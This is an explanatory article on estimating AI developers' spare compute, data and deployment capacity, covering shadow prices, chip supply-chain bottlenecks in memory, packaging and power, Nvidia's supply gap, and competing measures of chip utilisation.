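# Indicators of spare compute, data and deployment capacity in AI development

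## What it means for an AI developer to have spare capacity

Companies that develop artificial intelligence need computing power, data to train their models, and enough running machines to serve the people who use the finished models. They rarely say how close they are to running out of any of these, so investors, forecasters and governments estimate spare capacity from indirect signs, such as the rent for a chip, the wait for an order, or a sudden limit on what subscribers may do. Spare capacity is existing capacity that a company could put to a given use soon and at acceptable cost, but that does not currently serve that use. Production capacity is the most that chip factories, power suppliers and builders can produce in a period, whoever ends up with the output. Factories can run at full production capacity while chips they delivered last year are half idle.

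### What the chips do

"Compute" means computing power, which people count in chips, chip-hours or arithmetic operations. Most of the compute in AI comes from GPUs, also called accelerators or AI chips, which carry out huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. A trained model is a long list of numbers called weights. To run it, a chip fetches the weights from memory and multiplies them by other numbers that represent the text. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, describes this process for Kimi K2.6, an open model whose trillion weights fill 500 gigabytes. While the chips read a user's request, the arithmetic takes most of the time and the link to memory is little used. When they write the answer, they must fetch the weights again for each token (about three quarters of an English word), and the arithmetic units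 are mostly idle. Operators use some of this idle time to start on the next user's request. So even within a single machine, one resource can be short while another has spare capacity.

Developers use their chips for research experiments, training runs and inference. Research experiments include testing ideas at various scales, training models that will not be released, and generating artificial training data. A training run is the long computation that produces a named model, in which the chips pass training data through the model and adjust its weights. Inference is running the trained model to answer requests, and a company's deployment capacity is how much inference it can supply at acceptable speed with the chips it has running.

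Experiments use more compute than most people would guess. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final training runs took about 10% of what OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. Its estimates for two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, are about 12% and 23%. The share that goes to inference is less certain. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) describes the split between inference and other uses as "largely unobserved" and assumes half and half in estimating the size of the American AI sector. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts inference at close to half for OpenAI in 2025. At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at most 27% of compute spending went to serving customers in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s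 IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Staff use makes these figures slightly less precise, since an engineer who asks Claude for code uses inference that the accounts record as research.

Anthropic describes its compute in its filing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". An hour of compute used for one workload is therefore unavailable to the others, and whether the company is short of chips depends on how valuable that hour would have been to them.

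### Binding limits and shadow prices

A limit binds if loosening it would immediately let a company do more of what it wants; otherwise, it has slack. The usual measure of how much a limit binds is the shadow price, which is the gain from one more unit of a resource when the company adjusts its plans to make the best use of it. McCarl and Spreen (2020), in *Duality in Linear Programming*, define it as "the marginal value of each constraint's resources".

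Take an invented company with 1,000 chips. Every month it serves its users and trains a new model from scratch. One chip can serve 100 users and earns $3,000 a month that way, while a chip assigned to training adds $2,000 to the value of the new model. There are 60,000 people in the queue, enough to occupy 600 chips. The dataset can keep 500 chips usefully at work, and beyond that the training run only goes over old text again and learns nothing. With *x* chips serving and *y* chips training, the company wants to

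maximise 3,000*x* + 2,000*y*, subject to *x* + *y* ≤ 1,000, *x* ≤ 600 and *y* ≤ 500.

Serving pays better than training, so the company uses 600 chips to serve all its users and trains on the remaining 400, for a total of $2.6 million a month. The training run uses only four-fifths of what the dataset could support. If another 200 chips arrive, 100 join the training run, which then uses the whole dataset, and the other 100 are idle. The table gives the monthly gain from one more unit of each resource, before and after the new chips arrive.

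| One more unit of | With 1,000 chips | With 1,200 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chips (one) | $2,000 | $0 |
| Users in the queue (one hundred) | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Data (enough for one more training chip) | $0 | $2,000 |

With 1,000 chips, new data is worthless to this company, and new users are worth only the difference between the value of using chips to serve them and the value of using those chips for training. With 1,200 chips, the company should buy data and advertise, even though the data and the users are the same. A shadow price holds only until a different limit becomes binding, which is one reason an old statement that a company is "compute-constrained" or "data-constrained" may no longer be true after its next delivery of chips.

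Textbooks often define a binding constraint more loosely. *What if analysis?* (USMA, 2025), lesson notes from the US Military Academy, defines a constraint as binding when the best plan uses all of the resource. The two definitions usually agree, but full use alone does not prove a shortage. If the invented company had exactly 1,100 chips, all of them would have work, yet one more would add nothing.

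A company can also use the shadow price to decide what to pay for capacity. According to a textbook passage from Taylor & Francis, it should buy while the market price is below the shadow price and sell when it is above. If a chip rents for $1,500 a month, the company with 1,000 chips should rent 100 more and stop. But *The Precise Management Meaning of a Shadow Price* points out that the shadow price already allows for any costs included in the estimate of what a unit earns. If the $2,000 from a training chip were left over after paying the ordinary rent of $1,500, the company could afford up to $3,500 for the next one.

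A real developer would not leave a hundred chips idle, because researchers would use them for experiments, perhaps worth $200 a chip. The shadow price would then be $200, and every chip would be busy both before and after the delivery. An outside observer counting busy chips could not distinguish a company willing to pay $2,000 for one more chip from one willing to pay $200.

### Capacity in official statistics

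Governments have measured something like this for factories for decades. The US Federal Reserve publishes a monthly release, the G.17, on how much of American industry's capacity is in use. Its *Capacity Utilization Explanatory Notes* define capacity as "sustainable maximum output", the most a plant can keep producing on a realistic work schedule, allowing for normal downtime and assuming it can get the inputs it needs. Utilisation is output divided by capacity. In an example from the Federal Reserve's *Capacity and Capacity Utilization Methodology*, a production index of 100 and a surveyed utilisation rate of 80% imply a capacity of 100/0.8, or 125.

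The word "sustainable" excludes short bursts of production. The survey behind most of the manufacturing figures has a separate question about how much a plant could produce in a national emergency, according to the Census Bureau's *Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity Utilization FAQs*. On the ordinary measure, plants normally have a good deal of unused capacity. Utilisation was 76.4% in October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Industrial Production Declines 0.4 Percent Amid Utilities Downturn* (2026), about 3 points below its average since 1972. Manufacturing as a whole has exceeded 90% only in wartime.

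The Federal Reserve's G.17 release assumes that inputs are available when it measures capacity, so a car plant that cannot get steel keeps its full capacity and shows low utilisation. By the same logic, a hall of finished chips waiting for an electricity connection would count as unused capacity. A developer could not run anything on those chips, so they are not spare capacity in the sense that matters to it.

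The G.17 does not cover AI developers. The Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026) limits the industrial sector to manufacturing, mining, and electric and gas utilities. Newspaper and book publishers count as manufacturers for historical reasons, but the plant survey leaves out software publishers. Other official figures do not fill the gap because, as Korinek and McKelvey note, AI activity is spread across dozens of industry categories. Britain has the same problem. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) report *Data centres and the UK National Accounts* (2026) explains that a data centre owned by a property company can be counted under real estate. A revised industrial classification will reach the national accounts in 2031 at the earliest, and the ONS does not expect it to help.

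The US energy statistics agency, EIA (2026), began pilot studies of data centres in March 2026, and its head has told Congress that they will lead to a compulsory national survey. The questions cover electricity, sites and equipment. An OECD working paper, *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, counts the places in each country where big cloud companies offer AI chips, but does not measure how much of that compute is free. Even if a survey put the Federal Reserve's question to AI developers, output would be hard to measure in a consistent unit. Epoch AI estimates that the same stock of chips, running the same model, can write anywhere from 500 million to 20 billion tokens a second, depending on the length of users' requests.

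### Three kinds of spare capacity

Some capacity is idle now. Chips sit unused between experiments, when jobs crash, and when engineers stop to look for errors, which is why Denain and Wu expect research to get less arithmetic out of each dollar of compute than a final training run does. Demand from users also rises and falls over the day. Anthropic has cut its customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to use its services at other times, which suggests that it has spare capacity then. However, some idle time is what the Federal Reserve would call normal downtime, not spare capacity. Companies also measure utilisation in several ways that give very different numbers.

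Other capacity is in use, but on low-value work that could give way to something better. This is probably the largest kind of spare capacity, and the hardest to see. Anthropic reported in its filing that it had consistently faced more demand than its compute could meet, while in the same months roughly two thirds or more of its compute spending went on training, research and internal use. It was short of chips for customers given the value it placed on research, and a manager who valued research less would have found plenty to spare in the same fleet. In principle, a developer should move compute hours between uses until the last hour is worth the same in each. Epoch AI reasoned similarly in an older analysis, *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, that developers free to shift compute should spend comparable amounts on the two. But even the people running an experiment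 can only guess its value, and outsiders have little chance of telling from a company's accounts which experiments were marginal.

A developer can also get capacity from another company within months. SpaceX, which trains its own models, now rents some of its data centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. There is a lot of compute outside the leading developers. Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. On Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the AI laboratories of Meta and SpaceX together used about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts the world total in 2026 at around 20 million. Most of the remainder already has users, so a developer that wants it must outbid them. Getting newly made chips takes longer because they must first be ordered, built,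 installed and powered. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and Tom's Hardware reports that the company links this to a rise in its revenue per dollar of compute from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

### Why data is different

A company cannot save tonight's idle chip-hours to meet tomorrow's demand. The closest it can come is to use them for training, which produces a lasting model, and Korinek and McKelvey accordingly treat training as investment in "model capital". Data is not used up in this way. A company can train on the same dataset again next month, and a rival with a copy can train on it at the same time without reducing what the company can use. National accountants are starting to make a similar distinction. The ONS records cloud computing services as something businesses use up in production, while the 2025 international standard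 for national accounts will recognise data as an investment asset.

A developer has spare data if it could get text, images or recordings at acceptable cost that it has not yet trained on, or if another pass over the data it already holds would still improve the model. Neither involves unused hours or anything visibly idle, so a shortage of data is harder to spot from outside than a shortage of chips.

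### Why forecasters care

Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for inference, at a fixed model size and request length, grows about 3.4-fold a year, while its rough proxies for demand grow about tenfold. If chips are the binding limit, use of the largest models can grow only about as fast as the chip supply, and higher prices or tighter quotas must hold back the rest, unless developers find ways to serve each request with less compute. If developers have spare capacity, use can jump without new chips. Anthropic could have served nearly 50% more usage by raising customers' share of its compute from 27% to 40%, assuming the chips were interchangeable and each request used the same amount of compute. Giving customers all of its compute would have let it serve 3.7 times as much, slightly more than a year's growth in world supply at Epoch AI's rate, but would have stopped all work on the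 next model.

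## From chip factories to computers in use

A handful of factories make the world's AI chips. A silicon wafer processed today will probably not do useful work for an AI developer for another seven to ten months. Epoch AI estimates that factories make the arithmetic part of a chip about 16 weeks before the chip ships, and the buyer then needs roughly three to six months to get it running. Along the way, a chip can wait for memory, a server, a building with electricity, or a customer. Output can therefore rise at one stage without giving AI developers more working chips.

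### Wafers, memory and packaging

An AI chip combines logic dies with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The logic dies, small rectangles of silicon cut from a wafer, do the arithmetic, and the memory holds the data and feeds it to them. A packaging step called CoWoS mounts both on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all the logic dies for AI and does the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory.

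Analysts measure logic chip production in wafers. Epoch AI estimates the number of wafers by dividing the revenue TSMC reports for each generation of manufacturing process by an estimated price per wafer, then scaling up the result because TSMC has only about 90% of the market. By this estimate, 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers were available for the chips of 2025, and the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 12% of them. AI's share depends heavily on what it is measured against. In an analysis that Tom's Hardware reported, AI chips accounted for under 0.2% of all the wafers that factories started in 2024 but about 20% of the chip industry's revenue.

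TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI uses outside estimates of 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. According to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, memory makers quote HBM capacity as the number of wafers in which they can make the vertical connections that link the layers of a stack. Epoch AI instead measures HBM in dollars, starting from Micron's estimates that the whole market was worth $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

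A chip needs all the parts, so output is the smallest of three numbers:

chips = min(chips the logic allows, chips the packaging allows, chips the memory allows).

Suppose that in one quarter there are enough logic dies for 2.5 million chips, enough packaging capacity for 2.2 million, and 576 million gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, so memory limits output to 2 million chips. Logic dies for another 500,000 chips pile up, and a new packaging line would not raise output. If designers switched to a chip with half as much memory, packaging would become the limit, at 2.2 million chips.

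The main limit on AI chip production has shifted from packaging to memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) dates the packaging shortage to late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers took nearly all of TSMC's packaging output. TSMC then expanded, and their share fell to 80–85%. Memory then became scarce, partly because the B300 holds more than twice as much as the H200. The four designers spent about $30 billion more on components in 2025 than in 2024, and about $20 billion of the increase went to high-bandwidth memory. Logic was less of a limit because the designers could outbid phone and PC makers for wafers. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027, and expects logic to become a more serious limit as Nvidia's new Rubin chips move to a more advanced process.

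The packaging share is better evidence of tight supply than the memory share. Epoch AI compares packaging use with estimated capacity, so a share close to 100% means that the lines were nearly full. It compares memory use with the size of the market, which is roughly what the makers sold. Almost all HBM goes into AI chips, so the four designers would account for a very large share of sales even in a glut. Prices are better evidence of a memory shortage, and in August 2026 Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, spoke of "extreme pricing conditions in memory" that were getting worse.

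Unfinished chips appear in company accounts as inventory. At the end of the third quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI, Nvidia held some Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200 and B300) whose logic dies TSMC had made but not yet packaged. Nvidia's inventory reached $32 billion in the summer of 2026, as it prepared to launch Rubin. Inventory can grow because parts are waiting for a scarce component, because a launch is near, or because customers have stopped buying. The total does not show how much each contributes, although a large stock of finished chips would worry Nvidia much more than a large stock of unpackaged dies.

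### From the sale to a powered building

Finished chips go to companies such as Dell and Supermicro, which build them into servers and whose order books are a separate indicator. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database estimates how many chips the five largest designers have sold, mostly from revenue, prices and analysts' reports. The top of most of its ranges is about twice the bottom. It aims to count chips that are ready to install, whether or not anyone has switched them on. It only approximates this, because Nvidia may record a sale when a server maker takes the chips, before any cloud company has them. Customs records help check where the chips end up. Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses them to estimate that 72% of the compute delivered since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China.

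Growth estimates also depend on the unit used. Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips are more powerful. H100-equivalents account for this difference, but they measure only peak arithmetic speed. Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year when it also accounted for memory and the links between chips, compared with 2.6-fold for arithmetic alone.

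According to Epoch AI, the compute that the designers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. An older Epoch AI figure of 3.3-fold a year since 2022 is for the total stock, which includes everything sold earlier. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year for several years, the stock's growth should slow towards that rate, because most of the stock will be recent.

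By the end of 2025 the designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how many of these were running. If installation takes one quarter, the chips in use at the end of December were those sold by the end of September, about 16 million. If it takes two quarters, the number is about 12 million.

Growth alone would produce much of this gap of 4 to 8 million, so it is not simply a count of hardware stranded in warehouses. The stock tripled in 2025, or grew by a factor of about 1.32 each quarter (the fourth root of 3). With a one-quarter wait, only 1/1.32 of the chips sold, or 76%, would be running at any moment, however smoothly installation went. If the stock doubled each year instead, the figure would be 84%. The running share can therefore improve just because sales have slowed.

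The wait between receiving AI chips and using them seems to be getting shorter. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and of weeks by the end of that year. In November 2026 Nvidia reported that the largest cloud companies had put its Rubin systems into production in about a month, twice as fast as the previous generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). These figures reflect well-prepared buyers and a seller's claims, so they probably understate the average wait.

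Data centre capacity is measured in gigawatts. Epoch AI estimated that an H100 needs about 1,700 watts at peak, including the server, network and cooling, so a gigawatt runs about 590,000 of them. Newer chips do more work per watt. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, January 2026) reported an estimate that the chips sold so far needed over 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI bases such figures on the chips' rated power, and a data centre typically draws about twice that, so the data centres would need over 20 gigawatts.

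No one publishes a complete count of powered data centres. OpenAI has disclosed its capacity in gigawatts at the end of each year, and Nvidia expects the "neoclouds", newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to grow from about 3 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 8 at the end of 2026. Epoch AI tracks the construction of large sites through satellite images and building permits. Even a good count of gigawatts would be a poor measure of use, because data centres of all kinds draw only about 40–60% of their rated capacity on average.

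### The chain as a product of fractions

After packaging, the losses multiply. For a single developer,

chips at work = *S* × *r* × *a* × *w*,

where *S* is the number of chips sold worldwide, *r* the fraction that are running, *a* the fraction of running chips assigned to this developer, and *w* the fraction of the developer's chips that are doing useful work. Take Epoch AI's 20 million for *S* and 0.8 for *r*, and suppose that the developer has a tenth of the running chips and keeps half of them usefully busy. It then has 20 million × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 800,000 H100-equivalents at work, or 4% of what the factories have sold. The table shows this starting point and two invented changes.

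| | Start | Factories add 10 million chips, builders power 2 million | Software halves the compute each task needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold (*S*) | 20 million | 30 million | 20 million |
| Running (*r*) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Assigned to the developer (*a*) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Doing useful work (*w*) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| The developer's chips at work | 800,000 | 900,000 | 400,000 |

When power is short, the world's stock of chips grows by half but the developer's share of it grows by only an eighth, and 12 million chips are waiting to be used instead of 4 million. A developer that was short of compute at the start is probably still short. In the software case, no new chips are made, but the developer can do the same work with half its chips, which leaves 400,000 to spare.

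Microsoft is the best-known case of chips without power. In late 2025 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that he had "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", as TechRadar reported. He blamed a lack of "warm shells", meaning buildings with power and cooling already in place. He did not say how many chips were waiting or for how long, so it isn't clear whether this was a serious shortage of buildings or a delay of a few months.

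Memory and power can also be scarce at the same time. In October 2026, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, named data centre space, power and memory as limits on his cloud business and said he did not expect the shortage to end in 2027, according to The Hans India's *AWS capacity sold out for 2026, much of 2027 already booked*. Nadella, by contrast, complained of having chips and nowhere to put them.

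Slack from better software is harder to document because companies do not announce it. Epoch AI expects efficiency gains to let smaller, cheaper models quickly catch up with today's best ones. A company that moves its users to such a model frees chips immediately, but this would not show up in any of the physical counts. The slack may not last, because cheaper requests usually bring more requests, and the company's researchers will use whatever capacity is left.

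A cancelled lease also creates slack without any change in factory output, although it may only move slack from the tenant to the landlord. Microsoft's case shows how hard such changes are to interpret. After leasing and building heavily for OpenAI in 2023 and 2024, Microsoft went through what SemiAnalysis calls a "Big Pause" and slowed data centre construction in early 2025. Within the year it was short of buildings, although outsiders could reasonably have taken the slowdown as a sign of excess capacity. Redmondmag (2025) suggested that a lack of power had caused the slowdown. Microsoft may instead have misjudged demand and caused the shortage by slowing construction. The public evidence does not settle which explanation is right.

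### Nvidia's supply gap

The shortage Nvidia described in August 2026 was at the factory end. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress told investors that customers' forecasts pointed to "our growth doubling next year", but Nvidia expected to grow by only about 70% in fiscal 2028 (roughly calendar 2027) because it could not get enough supply. Kress expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least the end of that year. Nvidia's growth forecast was still well above what Wall Street had expected, according to Fortune (2026).

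The widely quoted $100 billion gap comes from *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026), an analysis for the trade magazine CRN; Nvidia itself gave no dollar figure. Martin took Kress to mean that revenue could double. Analysts expected Nvidia's revenue to be about $411 billion in the current fiscal year. Growth of 70% would bring that to $699 billion and a doubling to $822 billion, which leaves $123 billion of demand that Nvidia could not meet. Nvidia estimates that it could earn about $40 billion per gigawatt of Rubin systems, so the gap is equivalent to about 3 gigawatts of data centres.

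The 70% figure is only a rough guide. It rests on customers' forecasts, not firm orders, and customers who fear a shortage have reason to ask for more than they need. Part of the 70% will be higher prices rather than extra compute, because Nvidia plans to charge more in fiscal 2028 to cover the cost of memory. The figure also reflects demand for new chips, which can be high while chips ordered last year are still waiting for a building to house them.

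By November Nvidia had raised its growth forecast from 70% to 75%, and Kress said that demand still exceeded supply. If customers' forecasts had stayed the same, the gap on the same $411 billion base would have shrunk to about $103 billion. But Nvidia gave stronger demand as one of its reasons for the increase, so the gap may not have shrunk at all. The shortage continued even though production was rising very quickly, with Nvidia reporting data centre revenue up 110% on the year before, so rapid growth in output does not show that a shortage is over.

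Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity have grown even faster than its sales, from $119 billion to $279 billion to $390 billion in successive quarters of 2026. The latest increase was mostly for memory over several years. Memory prices were also rising, so the dollar figures exaggerate the growth in volume. Nvidia is also paying to expand packaging through agreements worth almost $3 billion with Amkor, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026).

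### Why the world total says little about one company

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the five leading developers together probably had less than half of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now part of SpaceX) had a combined 20–30%. Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory had roughly another 15%, and the chips that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers might account for up to 5% more. Epoch AI did not fully break down the rest, which likely includes compute for smaller model developers, video and advertising recommendations, image generation, biology and robotics.

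The finding that the leading developers use less than half of the total is somewhat fragile, because it depends partly on how long chips take to install, which nobody outside the industry knows very precisely. Epoch AI's later figure for the five, about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, is 38% of the total if 16 million were running, but 51% if only 12 million were.

Even if the true share is 38%, little of the rest is available. Epoch AI calculates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of what they rent out is committed under long contracts, and Google commits about half of its AI compute to its cloud business. In the formula, the world total is *S* × *r*, and a developer's shortage or slack depends mostly on *a* and *w*, which can change greatly while the total stays the same.

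In the spring of 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of another data centre. The deal added no chips to the world's stock. Anthropic gained compute equal to about a quarter of its estimated total at the end of 2025, and xAI gave up the use of a large part of its own.

The world total matters to individual developers in the long run. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's grew threefold. If the two largest developers together had 20% of the total and kept growing at those rates, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. Eventually they could no longer grow by taking compute from others, and factory output would limit them directly. Epoch AI regards this as an illustration, not a forecast, and both growth rates rest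 on very few years of data.

### Which measures give early warning

Some measures change further in advance of working chips than others. The lead times estimated below combine Epoch AI's manufacturing times with an installation time of one to two quarters. If installation takes only a month, as Nvidia reported for Rubin, the lead times in the three middle rows are two to five months shorter.

| Measure | Source of the figures | When it moves, relative to chips at work |
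|---|---|---|
| Construction sites and permits | Epoch AI, from satellite images and public records | Months to years before |
| Supply commitments | Nvidia, every quarter | Up to several years before |
| Logic wafers | TSMC's revenue by process | 29 to 42 weeks before |
| Packaging | Market researchers | 21 to 34 weeks before |
| Chip sales | Nvidia and other designers | 13 to 26 weeks before |
| Compute used by each developer | Epoch AI | Published about nine months after |

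Outsiders get less warning than this. TSMC and Nvidia report quarterly, some weeks after the quarter ends, so much of the lead time has passed before anyone sees the figures. Epoch AI's estimates of who used what in December 2025 came out in September 2026, so they can help check a theory about the past but are almost no help in spotting a shortage.

Supply commitments and construction are the most valuable early signs, and they are more informative together. About 93% of Nvidia's revenue comes from data centres, so total revenue of around $700 billion in fiscal 2028 would include about $650 billion of data centre equipment. That equipment would need about 16 gigawatts of powered buildings at Nvidia's figure of $40 billion per gigawatt for Rubin, or 26 gigawatts at its figure of $25 billion for Blackwell. Some of it will replace older chips in existing buildings, and Google's and Amazon's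 own chips will need space too. If builders finish much less capacity in 2027 than all these chips need, chips will pile up in warehouses even if every factory meets its target.

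## How busy the chips are

Outsiders know less about the fraction of a developer's chips doing useful work than about any earlier factor in the chain from factory to working chip. Companies publish "utilisation" figures, but the word has at least four meanings, and depending on the meaning, one figure can be nearly three times as high as another for the same machines.

### Four readings from one cluster

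Operators run AI chips in clusters, groups of machines with fast connections between them. Scheduling software assigns the chips to users, and the share assigned is one measure of utilisation. Users may leave their assigned chips idle, so operators also measure the share of time a chip is running a program. Even then, the program may use only part of the chip's speed because it has to wait for data from memory or other chips. Engineers therefore compare the arithmetic the chips perform with their peak, the most they could perform. Some of that arithmetic is wasted because, after a failure, a program returns to its last saved state, called a checkpoint, and repeats everything it has done since.

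A hypothetical cluster of 1,000 chips has 100,000 chip-hours available over 100 hours. The scheduler assigns 95,000 of them. Users run programs for 90,000 and spend the other 5,000 loading data, restarting after failures or leaving sessions open. While programs run, the chips perform 40% of their peak arithmetic, or 0.9 × 40% = 36% of peak over all the available hours. The programs save a checkpoint every two hours, and a failure stops them about once in every 20 hours of running. On average a failure comes halfway between two checkpoints and wipes out an hour's work, or one twentieth of the total. The arithmetic that isn't lost is therefore 36% × 0.95 = 34.2% of peak.

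| Measure | Formula | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | chip-hours assigned to a user ÷ chip-hours available | 95% |
| Running time | chip-hours with a program running ÷ chip-hours available | 90% |
| Arithmetic share | operations performed ÷ peak operations in the available chip-hours | 36% |
| Useful progress | operations that did not have to be repeated ÷ peak operations in the available chip-hours | 34% |

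A cloud company that rents out these machines could truthfully report 95% utilisation, and an engineer who works on them could truthfully report 34%. The engineer would get 40% by counting only the hours when the cluster was running. Some operators measure useful progress in hours instead of operations, which here gives 85.5%. The "GPU utilisation" figure in Nvidia's standard monitoring tool measures running time, so it can show 100% for a program that uses only a small part of the chip.

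Little of the gap between 95% and 34% is spare capacity. The 5,000 unassigned chip-hours are spare if they come in usable blocks. The 5,000 hours in which users hold chips without running anything might also be spare if the users would give them up. The largest loss, 54 points, comes from programs that run below peak. An operator can recover only part of that loss, and doing so requires rewriting software.

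### Reading the counters on every chip

Nvidia has tried to measure the arithmetic share across all of its own clusters. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Normally, the training software calculates how many operations the model needs and divides by the time taken and the chips' peak speed. The result is called model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU (FLOPs are floating-point operations, the arithmetic that models use). When Nvidia reviewed its clusters, only about 20% of the workloads reported an MFU, and some of the reports were badly wrong. One job on 288 chips seemed to be among the best in the fleet at 54%, but the chips' own counters gave 26%. The software had assumed that parts of the model worked with lists of 2,048 numbers when they worked with 512, which inflated its count of operations about threefold.

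Nvidia's alternative needs only two readings from each chip. One is the share of clock cycles in which the chip's matrix-multiplication circuits are active. These circuits do almost all the arithmetic, since matrix multiplications make up 99.8% of the operations in a typical layer of a language model. The other reading is the speed of the clock. The estimate, which the team calls overall FLOP utilisation (OFU), is

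OFU = share of cycles in which the matrix circuits are active × current clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed.

Clock speed matters because chips slow down to limit heat and power. In one test, an H100 that only multiplied large matrices averaged 1,352 megahertz, against a maximum of 1,830 for this kind of work. At that speed, its OFU could not have exceeded 74%, even if the circuits had never paused. So 100% is not a realistic target, and the gap between a chip's OFU and 100% overstates what better software could recover.

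The team first checked the method on matrix multiplications, where it knew exactly how many operations the task required. It ran 500 of them, for five minutes each, on each of seven combinations of chip and number format. The raw OFU was usually one or two points too high, because the software cuts matrices into tiles and fills incomplete tiles with zeros, and the counters include the arithmetic on those zeros. After a correction for this, at least 95% of the estimates for each combination were within two points of the true figure.

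Across 608 real training jobs on 8 to 5,888 H100s, the average was 25.1% by the software's count and 25.0% by the counters. The match was looser for individual jobs, where the two figures differed by 6 percentage points on average and had a correlation of only 0.53, where 1 is perfect. The correlation rose to 0.78 once the team excluded 82 jobs with miscounts like the one above. Leaving out jobs that disagree tends to raise a correlation, but the exclusion seems fair because the team had found the errors in the software. The OFU is thus better evidence about a whole fleet, or a large job over several days, than about a small job.

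The arithmetic share does not measure useful progress, because the counters include unnecessary operations. It also depends on the number format. During a month-long run on 6,144 chips, engineers sometimes switched from a mix of short number formats to 16-bit numbers only. The chips kept doing roughly the same number of operations per second, but the share rose because their peak speed is lower for 16-bit numbers. Two companies with the same arithmetic share may therefore be getting quite different amounts of work from identical chips.

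The review that prompted this work found that Nvidia's training jobs averaged about 20% of peak over two weeks, while the team considers 35–50% healthy. The average covers only jobs that reported an MFU, but it suggests Nvidia was getting perhaps half of what it thought its own chips should deliver. Some of the causes were mundane. For example, a robotics group had left a debugging option on in its training code, so its 256 H100s spent most of their time waiting for unnecessary checks. Removing the option raised the OFU 2.5-fold, equivalent to adding 384 chips at the old speed.

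Outsiders cannot read these counters, so they depend on leaks for figures from the leading developers. The Information reported that xAI had an MFU of about 11% on roughly 500,000 Nvidia chips, citing a person who had seen an internal memo. If all those chips were training models and engineers could raise MFU to 35%, xAI would get about 3.2 times as much arithmetic from them. That improvement might take many months, and the leaked figure does not show how much of the shortfall came from poor software and how much from chips that had no job to run.

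SpaceX, xAI's parent company, also struggled with Colossus 1 before leasing the site to Anthropic. Citing Bloomberg, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company ran into delays and mismatched chips when it connected the site to its other data centres. The lease showed SpaceX how much rent it gave up on any chips it wasted, and by November 2026 Elon Musk was warning engineers that "wasting GPUs" was a firing offence, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026).

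### Alibaba's full but quiet fleet

The largest public record of a working fleet comes from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyses six months of data on 155,410 chips shared by 81 Alibaba departments. The fleet runs product recommendations, image recognition, chatbots and a good deal of training, but Alibaba trains its largest models on separate, dedicated clusters.

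High-priority jobs, which keep their chips for as long as they need them, held 68% of the fleet on average. Alibaba fills most of the rest with low-priority jobs, which are charged less and must leave when a high-priority job needs the space. This raised assignment to 93%. The low-priority jobs are mostly batch work such as testing models and generating data, and they take an average of 13 seconds to clear out. Alibaba can therefore reclaim about 25% of the fleet almost at once, which an outsider could not tell from the 93% figure alone. The displaced jobs lose any work done since their last checkpoint.

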